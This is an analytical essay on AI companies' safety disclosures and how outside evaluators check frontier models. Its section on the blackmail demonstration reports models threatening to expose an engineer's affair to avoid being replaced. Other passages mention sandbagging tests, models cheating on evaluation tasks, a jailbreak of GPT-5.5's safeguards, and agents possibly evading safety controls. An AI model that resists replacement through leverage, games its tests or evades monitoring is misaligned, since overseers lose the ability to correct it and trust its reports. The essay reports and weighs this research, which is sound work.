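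Karnofsky's account supports the middle step of this argument, since he felt pressure to reach a reassuring conclusion when an alarming one would have been expensive. OpenAI's decision to rate Astra Critical is evidence against the argument, as is its admission that it would probably miss some covert underperformance by the model. The cards could also improve, because AI systems can repeat experiments and read far more test records than people can, and because governments and rivals have more reason to check a card when the stakes are higher. The prediction also assumes that bad news hurts a company, which critics who accuse companies of exaggeration deny.

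### The charge that companies overstate risk

In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry gets rules written for its own benefit. A month later, Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to automate much of a spying campaign. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator who had called for regulation that companies were using "dubious studies so that open source models are regulated out of existence". Mistral has similarly complained about a handful of companies deciding what is safe.

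These critics have interests too. Sacks worked for an administration that opposed state regulation of AI, and LeCun's employer had released models that anyone could download. But a company could still gain from alarm about AI. If a law requires expensive tests and security, a company that already has them can comply more easily than a new competitor. Customers may also see a demonstration in which a model resorts to blackmail as evidence that the model is clever.

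A company's motive to exaggerate doesn't show that its results are wrong. To show that, critics would need a case in which a company claimed a danger and outsiders with proper access found less danger. Astra's Critical rating comes close, because Irregular's results alone would not have justified it. But OpenAI also relied on experiments that Irregular did not run.

The commercial benefit of exaggerating a model's dangers is also uncertain, because the government may believe the company and restrict the model. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index describes how Anthropic revealed that its Mythos model could find and exploit thousands of unknown software flaws. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a successor with safeguards, in June, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it within days on national security grounds. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later faced similar restrictions.

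Anthropic's lobbying gives some support to the suspicion about rules, but not in the way Sacks and LeCun suggested. Calvin complains that a draft bill Anthropic shared with Congress would override significant parts of state law and make it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model. thezvi thought the bill was not clearly better than no bill. If Calvin is right, Anthropic used its influence to seek lighter rules for itself, which better fits the charge that companies understate risks.

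### Whether both charges can be true of one company

A company can exaggerate both what its model can do and how well its safeguards work, even though it can't overstate and understate the same risk in the same statement. It then tells customers and officials that the model is powerful enough to be dangerous and that the company has it under control. OpenAI said roughly this about Astra when it rated the model Critical and released it two days later. An honest company with a dangerous model and good safeguards would have said the same, so the statement alone can't show whether OpenAI exaggerated the model's abilities or its safeguards.

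A company's incentive to distort a finding depends partly on what the finding would require it to do. Under Anthropic's old policy, a result above one of the next thresholds could have meant a pause, so there was pressure to find that the model fell short. A general warning about future models triggers no such duty, so a company can exaggerate it with fewer consequences. Readers therefore have most reason to doubt reassurances that a model falls just below a threshold with serious consequences for the company, and warnings that commit the company to nothing.

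Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy gives the company less reason to hide a dangerous result, as Karnofsky says, but it also makes a warning less convincing, because the company no longer has to pause when it issues one. Williams and Freund point out that a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the risk seriously, and that a risk report in which the company admitted to unacceptable risk but defended a release would not have the same effect.

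Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has faced both accusations. Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* describes the tension between his call in September 2026 for the industry to slow down and his company's preparations to sell shares to the public. Replying to Calvin, Amodei listed sacrifices Anthropic had made, including delaying Mythos, filtering biology requests aggressively, clashing with the US defence department and refusing to sell to companies based in China. thezvi agrees that the sacrifices were substantial, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission, and that it would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

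On 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). No rule forced it to do this, and it had dropped its pledge nine months earlier. That counts against the view that, without the pledge, it would put every release ahead of safety. But the pause doesn't cover development, and Amodei still thinks stopping or pausing development would be "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic also set the terms of the pause itself, so it can decide when the models are safe enough to release.

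## The case for outside assessors, private or public

Anthropic has the power to end its own pause, which is more freedom than its chief executive, Amodei, thinks companies should have. On the day of the pause, he warned people not to trust big technology companies to regulate themselves (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

People who agree with that warning disagree about who should check the companies. Some want private evaluators to work inside the companies by agreement, so the work can start at once. Others say a company can narrow or cancel an agreement, so assessors need legal powers that only a government can give.

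### Private evaluators working by agreement

In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every company building the most advanced models should give a team of outside evaluators permanent access, much like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its training methods and the finished models' behavior. Amodei wanted the industry to slow down, and he saw embedded evaluators as the way to verify that a company had done so. Without them, its rivals would have to take its word. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that they can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it claims.

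He also called on governments to require other companies to do the same, but he didn't want to wait for them because he worried that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. A law could easily take longer than that, and the US government wasn't planning one anyway. President Trump praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing", according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). So in the short term, the United States would probably have either voluntary embedded evaluators or none at all.

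The California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which a group of experts wrote for the state's governor in 2025, claims three strengths for third parties: scale, diversity and independence. Many more people can look for problems than any company employs, they know about different things, and they don't depend on the model's success. These are good arguments for a large and varied field of evaluators, but they apply less well to a few people a company picks to work in its offices. These embedded evaluators give up some scale and diversity, and perhaps some independence, in return for seeing much more.

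That exchange has already produced useful findings. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents for misbehaviour, and had found several new vulnerabilities. Earlier in the year, METR assessed the risk of AI agents acting against their developers' intentions at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, none of which was legally required to take part.

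Amodei's pledge also spread as he hoped. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it, and at the end of September six companies signed a White House accord promising to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as NPR reported. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi called them credible partners and credited OpenAI with acting voluntarily.

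METR claims less for this work than some of its admirers do. Its proposal of 14 October 2026 states that it offers no assurance of safety. Years earlier, when people began to describe METR as an auditor, it made a similar disclaimer. A statement reproduced in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says that METR had not audited GPT-4 or Claude, and that its early work on them consisted of "informal pilots". METR's priority was to develop methods that anyone, including a government, could use. On this view, voluntary evaluation is partly a way to learn what a proper inspection would involve before the law requires one. OpenAI similarly says that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it hopes to help develop them.

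### Why critics want public power

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (September 2026), SE Gyges argues that assessors need public power because a check the company can revoke is no check at all. An assessor who needs the company's permission can keep working only while the company is happy with the arrangement.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) starts from Anthropic's commercial position. He agrees with Amodei that competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. Even if Amodei's concern is genuine, Karpf doesn't want the leading company to decide how the industry polices itself.

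Julie Andersen Hill, a specialist in banking regulation and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, objects to the design of the scheme. iFeng's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese account of a CNBC report, reports her view that if AI companies pick the evaluators, control what they see and can ignore their conclusions, the result looks a lot like an internal compliance department. Anthropic could set one up without government help. She suspects that the companies mainly want somebody to look inside and tell the public that everything is fine. METR's refusal to offer any assurance partly addresses her concern, but a company can still benefit from the impression that METR has approved its models, whatever METR writes.

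Evaluators don't claim to have a veto. In the same account, Albert Ziegler, who leads AI work at the security company XBOW and has tested unreleased models for Anthropic and OpenAI, says his team can find risks the developer missed and so force it to make an informed decision. This is still useful, because a company that releases a model after a written warning can't later claim it didn't know.

Events after September gave the critics some support. Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access", but nobody could hold OpenAI to that promise. WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that safety researchers found the actual programme much narrower, with limits on which staff the assessors could talk to freely. thezvi praised the choice of assessors but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's commitment.

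Dependence on goodwill can also affect what evaluators write, as METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) acknowledges. METR offered companies a "silent exit option", set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, and a careful evaluator might leave out weak claims anyway, but an inspector with a legal right of entry wouldn't have needed to offer companies a silent exit.

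By the end of November, Amodei had moved closer to the critics. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he proposed compulsory tests by government agencies or licensed third parties, and argued that even one company retreating from its voluntary commitments could endanger the public. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that his plan would let the government block models it judged unsafe. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who wants to ban superintelligent AI, was not satisfied and replied that blog posts are nice but laws are better.

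Amodei's newer plan shows that choosing between private and public assessors involves two decisions, who runs the tests and who has the power to act on the results. A government could license private evaluators to run the tests and keep that power for itself. The remaining disagreement is then mostly about whether voluntary evaluation leads towards such a system or gives politicians an excuse to delay it.

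### How far the comparison with banks holds

Amodei cites a precedent for his proposal: banking regulators sometimes place "supervisors" alongside a bank's employees. In the United States, three federal bodies do this, including the Federal Reserve (the central bank, or Fed) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. Their examiners meet staff and managers, read internal documents and follow the bank's daily business. An embedded evaluator at an AI company would do much the same work, but in a very different position.

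The biggest difference is legal power. Hill explains that bank examiners can order a bank to stop an activity, limit its growth, force changes in its management and, in extreme cases, close it. Amodei's evaluators could only investigate and report.

American bank supervision has tried non-binding criticism too. A bank must fix a problem that an examiner labels a "matter requiring attention", or it may eventually face formal enforcement and a fine. An "observation" is only advice. According to Zawya's *Wall Street banks push Fed to future-proof supervision overhaul, sources say*, two former officials said the Fed dropped observations in 2013 because the financial crisis showed that lenders were mostly ignoring them. That is a bad sign for voluntary evaluation, since an embedded evaluator's findings have about the same legal force as an observation.

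Evaluators do have one tool that bank examiners lack, which is publicity. When an examiner issues a "matter requiring attention", it is confidential, so the bank's customers don't hear about it. An evaluator who can publish a critical report may be able to embarrass a company into fixing a problem, especially if the company is about to sell shares or faces hostile politicians. This could make up for some of the evaluator's missing legal power, but only if the company can't block publication.

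AI assessment is also staffed very differently from bank supervision. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs contrasts the teams of resident examiners at large banks with the six METR researchers at Anthropic. He expects the METR researchers to spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. Apollo also has a team of six at OpenAI. Both arrangements are pilots, and other evaluators share the work. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

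More money won't quickly fix the shortage of researchers. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, yet its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said it was struggling to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* A government agency would have to recruit from the same small group, and would probably pay less than the AI companies do.

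An examiner who spends too long at one bank may start to see things as its managers do. The Comptroller's office therefore limits a lead examiner to five years at one bank, Chris Hughes notes in *شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي بحاجة إلى «رقابة لصيقة»*. Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook who wants a public AI supervisor on the banking model, suggests three years for AI because the technology changes so fast. Apollo's first assessment at OpenAI lasts only four months, which leaves its staff little time to grow too friendly with the company but also very little time to learn how it works. An evaluator who hopes for a second contract also has a reason to go easy on the company during the first.

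Bank supervision has also failed badly at times, despite its powers. Silicon Valley Bank had 19 open matters requiring attention when it collapsed in 2023, and a Fed review found that most of them did not focus on the problems that brought it down. AI evaluators could easily focus on the wrong problems too, since their tests are less mature. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure that test results reveal much about a model outside the specific settings of the test. An assessor with the legal power to block a model would still need good evidence to use that power well.

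Hill adds that regulators are often accused of being too close to the banks, and that constant supervision is expensive, which favours large firms over small competitors. The worry about small competitors, common in charges of regulatory capture, applies more strongly to compulsory supervision than to Amodei's original scheme, which cost smaller firms nothing unless they chose to join.

Hughes also wants to adapt bank stress tests for AI companies. Every year, the largest banks must show that they could survive a severe recession, and he says the Fed keeps the scenarios secret so that banks can't practise. AI companies would face surprise scenarios in which an AI system has gained control of a power grid or payment network, and would have to show that their staff could override it or shut it down. An evaluator that companies work with voluntarily could run such an exercise, but only a regulator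 could require every company to take part.

The banking precedent is a good argument for putting inspectors inside companies, but it gives little reason to expect them to succeed without legal power, because the bank supervisors Amodei cites have that power.

### What government institutes can and can't do

The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI test models for dangerous abilities, especially those that matter for national security, and the UK institute also tries to break companies' safeguards. Both test unreleased models only with the developer's permission, so neither supervises companies the way an examiner supervises a bank. *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) describes an American executive order that set up a review process for advanced models that year, but that process is also voluntary.

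The UK institute's work on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 shows both the institute's skill and the limits of this arrangement. The institute judged the model the best in the world at individual hacking tasks and found that it could complete a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. OpenAI planned to release the model publicly and rely on safeguards to block dangerous requests. After six hours of expert effort, the institute found a single jailbreak that got past those safeguards.

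OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed the fix. But the institute was unable to verify the final version of the safeguards, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), and OpenAI released the model anyway. The company had changed its safeguards in response to the institute, but it didn't have to wait for the institute to check whether the change had worked. Shakeel Hashim, who wrote the article, objects that the public had only OpenAI's word that GPT-5.5 wasn't dangerous, and argues that no developer should be the one to decide. He doesn't claim that the model was dangerous.

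Giving an institute a formal role doesn't help much if the institute is too small. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework under which CAISI would have to evaluate every frontier model before release. CAISI couldn't block a release, and if it missed a deadline, the developer could go ahead. The requirement would therefore be only as effective as CAISI's staff and tools allowed. A government could weaken the check by cutting CAISI's budget, without repealing the requirement.

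Politicians can also steer a public evaluator. In 2025, both governments removed the word "safety" from their institutes' names. The following year, the Commerce Department reportedly picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct CAISI, then changed its mind during the hiring process and chose Chris Fall, a former director of the Energy Department's Office of Science. The episode shows how much an agency inside a government department depends on that department's wishes, though a department can have good reasons for preferring one candidate, and some people would distrust a director who had just come from the companies.

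Even the Fed, which has far more formal independence than CAISI, has faced political pressure over how it supervises banks. cash.ch's *Wie die US-Regierung im Stillen die Unabhängigkeit der Fed beeinflusst* reports that the US Treasury pressed the Fed in 2025 to speed up a change that limits the grounds on which examiners can object to a bank's practices. In October that year, the Fed announced that it would reserve matters requiring attention for material financial risks and bring back non-binding observations. Michelle Bowman, who leads its bank supervision, says she wants examiners to concentrate on real risks. Scott Alvarez, who worked at the Fed for almost 36 years, argues that once politics enters supervision, the banks with influence over the government get their way. Anyone who wants public AI supervisors has to explain why AI companies, now among the richest and best connected in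 the country, would not use their influence in the same way.

Governments can stop a release, a power that no private evaluator can acquire by agreement. The US Commerce Department used this power when it made Anthropic suspend Claude Fable 5. It relied on export controls, a blunt way to deal with a dangerous model, and Anthropic then had to negotiate with the administration to bring its models back. Supporters of public assessors would prefer that the power be governed by published standards, so that a company could know in advance which results would stop a release. Supporters of private assessors can reply that if a government can shut off a product over a vague concern, some evaluators should remain outside its control.

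### The questions of fact behind the disagreement

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how far to trust companies or the state. But much of it depends on questions that evidence could answer:

- **Do AI companies fix problems when they are free to ignore them?** Banks mostly ignored observations before the financial crisis, but OpenAI changed its safeguards after the UK institute broke them. A public record of evaluators' recommendations and the companies' responses would help to settle this.
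- **Does a critical report cost an evaluator its access?** Evaluators who soften their reports may do so for no reason, or they may be reading their position correctly. A few harsh reports, followed by new contracts for the people who wrote them, would be strong evidence for the voluntary approach.
- **Can a public agency hire enough experts?** The UK institute suggests that a government can build a capable team. It is less clear that one could keep permanent teams inside several companies at once.
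- **Would a public evaluator's standards survive a change of government?** If they rose and fell with each election, companies might find it easier to wait for a friendlier administration than to improve.
- **Does voluntary evaluation make a law more likely?** It could give legislators tested methods and trained people, or it could persuade them that the problem is in hand.
- **How soon could a model cause a disaster?** If Amodei's estimate of 6 to 12 months is about right, evaluators have to start before any new agency could be ready. With several more years, a government would have time to build one properly.

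## Whether publishing gives companies authority over how risk is judged

Whoever checks the companies, whether private evaluators or a public agency, will start from the safety frameworks, test results and testing advice that the companies have already published. If other people adopt this material as the normal way to judge AI risk, the companies will have gained authority that nobody deliberately gave them.

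There are five ways publishing could give companies authority over how risk is judged. Legislators could turn the companies' frameworks into law. Researchers could rely more on company research than on anyone else's. Journalists and politicians could get their idea of the danger from company experiments. Everyone could treat a company's rating of its own model as settled. Outside evaluators could end up following rules that a company wrote. In each case it matters whether publication caused the influence, since a company can also have authority because nobody else has claimed it.

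### Company frameworks in law

A bill in Illinois comes close to making a company's own safety policy the legal standard. According to Transformer, the bill builds on laws in California and New York by adding checks that companies comply with their own safety policies. An auditor could catch a company violating its policy, but the company would still decide what the policy requires. For example, an auditor who only compared Anthropic's conduct with its current policy would have had nothing to object to when Anthropic dropped its AI R&D-4 threshold.

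The European Union sets more of the standard itself. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, and a voluntary code of practice lists risks to assess, including chemical and biological weapons and loss of control. Companies also adapt their documents to the law. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes a separate Frontier Governance Framework, in which the company applies parts of its Preparedness Framework to specific regulatory obligations.

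Most other governments haven't copied the companies' list of dangers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reviews laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills from jurisdictions including the EU, the UK, Japan, Brazil and Kenya. It excludes the United States and China, where companies build most of the leading models. Among the provisions on risk assessment, 21 covered fundamental rights and 21 covered hacking, while only 11 covered chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and 11 covered loss of control. Companies have nearly the opposite priorities. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) notes that their frameworks concentrate on those weapons, hacking and loss of control, and that most have no threshold for discrimination. NVIDIA and Cohere are exceptions.

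Governments have also left companies a lot of discretion over how AI is evaluated. Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on evaluating AI, of which 90 provide for self-assessment and 30 allow an independent third party, with some allowing both. Only six of the 136 are in binding law, and only two of those, in the EU and South Korea, impose an evaluation duty on the company that built the model. Most provisions also name a type of test without giving a benchmark or a pass mark, so a company that has to test its model can still decide what counts as passing, which is the most important part of the judgement.

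These numbers don't show that companies won lawmakers' trust by publishing. More of the provisions apply to organisations that use AI systems (43) than to those that provide them (40), so many of the self-assessments would be done by businesses that have never written a system card. The count also gives a line in a national strategy the same weight as a statute. Schwab and colleagues trace much of the language about risk to data protection law and find that governments often borrow independent checks from data protection and financial supervision. Lawmakers may have chosen self-assessment because it was cheap and familiar.

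### Companies' share of safety research

Companies look much more dominant in safety research when one counts citations rather than papers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six leading American universities. It covered 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and classified 1,178 of them as research on safety or reliability. Of these, 383 came from the companies and 795 from the universities.

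The companies had about 30% of the generative AI papers but 60% of the citations, with credit for joint papers divided according to the number of authors from each institution. OpenAI's 64 papers averaged 278 citations each, while Stanford's 828 averaged 24. In safety and reliability, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the universities.

The sample covers only eleven institutions, so it can't measure the companies' share of the whole field. Strauss and colleagues also excluded system cards, so the citations reflect the influence of the companies' research more than that of their published evaluations. The data also left out the citations of an OpenAI paper that other researchers had cited about 13,000 times, which probably makes the companies look less influential than they are.

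A later count suggests the companies play a much smaller role. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a LessWrong post, covers all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences from 2019 to 2026, except for one conference that had not yet taken place. An AI model classified 2,328 of the papers as safety research based on their titles and abstracts. Google DeepMind appeared on 107 of these, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Together that is about 10% of the safety papers, counting any shared papers more than once. The real figure may be slightly higher, because the search missed an estimated tenth of affiliations. Safety research grew from 0.3% of accepted papers to 8.3% over the period, and most of the growth came from researchers with no known link to the dedicated safety organisations and funders.

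Companies publish many of their results on their own websites, so counting conference papers misses some of their work. But the two counts are compatible, because a few companies can write a small share of the papers and still produce many of those that everyone else cites. They can do this without working closely with other researchers. *What holds AI safety together?*, which maps co-authorship across 200 safety papers, found that Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind produced the most papers per institution but ranked well below elite universities in centrality to the network.

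Researchers sometimes cite work to criticise it or borrow a method, so heavy citation doesn't prove that a company has epistemic authority. A company may have more influence over which subjects get attention. Strauss and colleagues found that corporate research concentrated on aligning and testing models before release, while work on ethics and bias came mainly from universities. The companies produced only eight papers on misinformation, compared with 53 from the universities. Only 4% of corporate papers dealt with high-risk uses and effects of released products, such as medical advice or persuasion. But the share was only 6% for universities, so the companies' priorities can't fully explain the lack of research on these subjects.

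Silva makes the stronger claim that company frameworks determine which evaluations people build, and that those evaluations affect which research gets funding. In a sample of 69,290 papers from ten conferences, Silva found that only 11% of safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Part of this gap comes from the definitions. Silva had a language model put each paper into a single category and defined discrimination as an ethics subject, so a paper mainly about discrimination would not have counted as safety research. The split between the two fields is real, but the data can't show that company frameworks caused it.

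### The blackmail demonstration

Companies can also reach people who never read research papers. In May 2025, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 described a test in which the model read a fictional company's emails and learned that the company was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

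Anthropic later extended the test to 16 models from several developers and described it in *Agentic Misalignment*. Each model played "Alex", an AI agent that monitored a company's email and could send messages without approval. In the main version, Anthropic instructed the model to serve American interests. The model then read that the company was adopting a more global outlook, that an executive called Kyle planned to replace the model later that day with a system that shared the new outlook, and that Kyle was having an affair.

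Anthropic deliberately made blackmail look like the only option. The emails implied that colleagues had failed to change Kyle's mind, that nobody above him would be available in time, and that his likely successors agreed with him. The researchers also kept revising the prompts to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave. They then ran the scenario 100 times with each model, and repeated it in a version where the replacement had the same goals as the current model.

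| Model | Blackmail rate: replacement and conflicting goals | Blackmail rate: replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | about 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | about 0% | about 0% |

When Anthropic removed both the threat and the conflict, no model blackmailed anyone. This is good evidence that the pressure in the scenario caused the behaviour. The rates are much less informative because they depended heavily on details of the setup. GPT-4.1 almost completely stopped blackmailing once its goals no longer conflicted with the company's. Direct instructions, including one not to use personal affairs as leverage, cut Opus 4's rate from 96% to 37%.

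Anthropic also prompted Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. The model blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was in a test. Anthropic thought artificial tests might therefore underestimate the problem, but warned that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour. The company knew of no similar case in real use. It released its code so that others could repeat the experiment.

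The story spread quickly. *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair* (Nolan, 2025), in Fortune, said in its opening summary that the test was fictional. Fox News was less careful. *Lawmakers, tech experts sound alarm over artificial intelligence's potential dangers* (Knutsson) told readers that the shocking results were "happening right under our noses". *When AI Blackmail Goes Viral* (Green) reports that the finding was still attracting new alarm nine months later and gives the original system card's rate as 84%.

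The blackmail test came up in Congress within about a month. On 25 June 2025, a House committee held a hearing on competition with China, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025). Neal Dunn, a Republican from Florida, asked about the test, according to thezvi's *Congress Asks Better Questions*. Jack Clark of Anthropic was one of the witnesses, so the company supplied both the evidence and an expert to explain it.

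David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, criticised the study on television. Fox Business' *Expert rips 'irresponsible' AI study over blackmail scenarios* presents his criticism as an attack on the study's blackmail scenarios. Critics who call the scenario contrived are right, and Anthropic said openly that it had closed off the ethical options. The critics' objection is a serious reason not to read 96% as the chance that an AI assistant will blackmail its user. It is a much weaker objection to Anthropic's actual conclusion that safety training did not reliably prevent such behaviour under pressure. A contrived test can establish that, and models from other companies behaved the same way even though Anthropic hadn't tuned the prompts for them.

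Publishing the experiment gave journalists and legislators a vivid example of a danger that few of them had discussed before, but Anthropic could not control what they concluded. Some drew stronger conclusions from the result than Anthropic did, and Sacks dismissed it. Critics could also use Anthropic's description of the method against the company, which they couldn't have done if it had published only the rates.

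### OpenAI's rating of GPT-5.5

A company has much more control when it rates its own model. The UK AI Security Institute found that GPT-5.5 could complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, but OpenAI, not the institute, decided in 2026 where the model stood on OpenAI's scale of hacking danger. OpenAI did not rate it Critical, a level the company first assigned to GPT-6 Astra that September.

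The definition of Critical leaves a lot to judgement. Under OpenAI's framework, OpenAI decides how much a simulated network reveals about the well-defended real systems in that definition.

Test scores can't settle the question either, because they depend on how much computation the tester allows. In one set of the institute's hacking tests, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%. The models were still improving at the highest limit. A company using a test with a lower limit could therefore place the same model lower on the scale.

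Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly on a test when it understood that high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of these runs, its written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test. The result is reassuring about this test, but it doesn't rule out that the model would hold back elsewhere.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public with safeguards, even though the institute hadn't been able to verify their final version. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had similar ability. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026), Anthropic held back a public release because the model could find and exploit software flaws. Either decision may have been reasonable, since OpenAI believed it could block dangerous requests and planned to give vetted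 users fewer restrictions. But as Transformer points out, nothing would have stopped Anthropic from doing what OpenAI did.

OpenAI would have had the same power to rate and release GPT-5.5 if it had never published a system card, and it would probably have faced less argument. Transformer could challenge the release because the institute's findings were public.

### OpenAI's playbook for evaluators

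On 29 May 2026, about a month after that argument, OpenAI published *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*, which recommends that evaluators state exactly what claim they are testing. The claim might be about what a model can do at its best, how well its safeguards hold, or how it compares with other models, and each of these needs a different set-up. Results depend heavily on the harness, the software that gives a model tools, keeps track of its progress and lets it retry failed steps. With a poor harness, a model may fail at something it could otherwise do.

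The playbook also lists ways a score can mislead. A model may have seen the answers during training, refused some of the questions, underperformed on purpose, or gotten credit by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, or the task itself may be broken. When METR tested GPT-5.4, for example, the model at first seemed able to complete tasks that take a skilled person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about six hours after METR reviewed the results and discounted those where the model had cheated.

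OpenAI's advice to evaluators is mostly sound, and some of it makes them less likely to miss dangerous abilities or understate what a model can do. OpenAI tells them to use the strongest credible set-up when they want to find a model's limits, and to call the score a lower bound if the model is still improving when the budget runs out.

OpenAI is shaping how outsiders measure its products. It asks evaluators to run its models at least once through Codex, its coding product, as a "common floor". This makes sense because many users work with the models that way, but it makes an OpenAI product part of the test equipment. OpenAI's playbook leaves open how outsiders should test for misaligned behaviour, on the grounds that more research is needed. Four months later, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over that kind of behaviour. The playbook also doesn't cover how a company should choose its evaluators,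 or what the company should do if they find something alarming.

OpenAI says it wants its recommendations to inform national and international standards, and it has several ways to promote them. It helped found the Appia Foundation, which will turn broad standards into criteria that assessors can check, and it takes part in the main international standards committee on AI. It also helped found the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. In its guidance on third-party assessments, the Frontier Model Forum (2025) says they can "complement and support" the work of a company's internal teams, which leaves the company's own assessment as the main one.

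Groups other than companies also write rules for evaluators. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), in which nine countries and the EU work together, issued a best-practice document. Outside evaluators also influence companies' ideas about testing. OpenAI takes many of the examples in its playbook from METR, Apollo and the UK institute. It praises METR for using the same tasks and scoring for every model in a comparison, and for retesting models when it changed its methods.

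Helping to design a test doesn't give an evaluator control over it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes authority over a test's design from authority over the computing power, data, money and model access it needs. It reviews twelve African evaluation projects and finds that evaluators with authority only over design were at most partly independent. In a 2025 joint test by government institutes, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks about fraud and translated material into Kiswahili, but Singapore and the UK led the exercise, and there is no record of Kenya running the models.

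An evaluator who tests an unreleased OpenAI model is in a similar position. OpenAI provides the model and advice on getting the most out of it, and decides whether to share the model's written reasoning. If the playbook became the official standard, OpenAI would also have supplied much of the method. OpenAI has clearly tried to shape official standards, but that is not evidence that governments have adopted its recommendations.

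### How far others accept the companies' judgement

Members of Congress questioned AI companies after the hacking incidents of summer 2026, which suggests that officials do not simply accept what companies conclude about their own models. On 10 August, 29 House Democrats wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic to demand an explanation, according to Reuters' *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026). They asked OpenAI how it monitored agents during tests and whether the models had evaded its safety controls, and they called for hearings. A month later, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, sent OpenAI his own request for details, as Rozen reported for Reuters.

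These politicians were unwilling to take the companies' word that everything was under control, but they still had to ask the companies what had happened. Earlier that year, OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed the staff of a House committee on their own models' hacking abilities, in what Axios called one of the first such briefings lawmakers had received.

A rival with the expertise to understand a company's claims about its own model may still not treat them as authoritative. When Anthropic said that Mythos was too dangerous for general release, OpenAI's Sam Altman compared the announcement to telling people you have built a bomb and then selling them a shelter. Altman had a commercial reason to mock a competitor, and he didn't show that Anthropic was wrong about the model.

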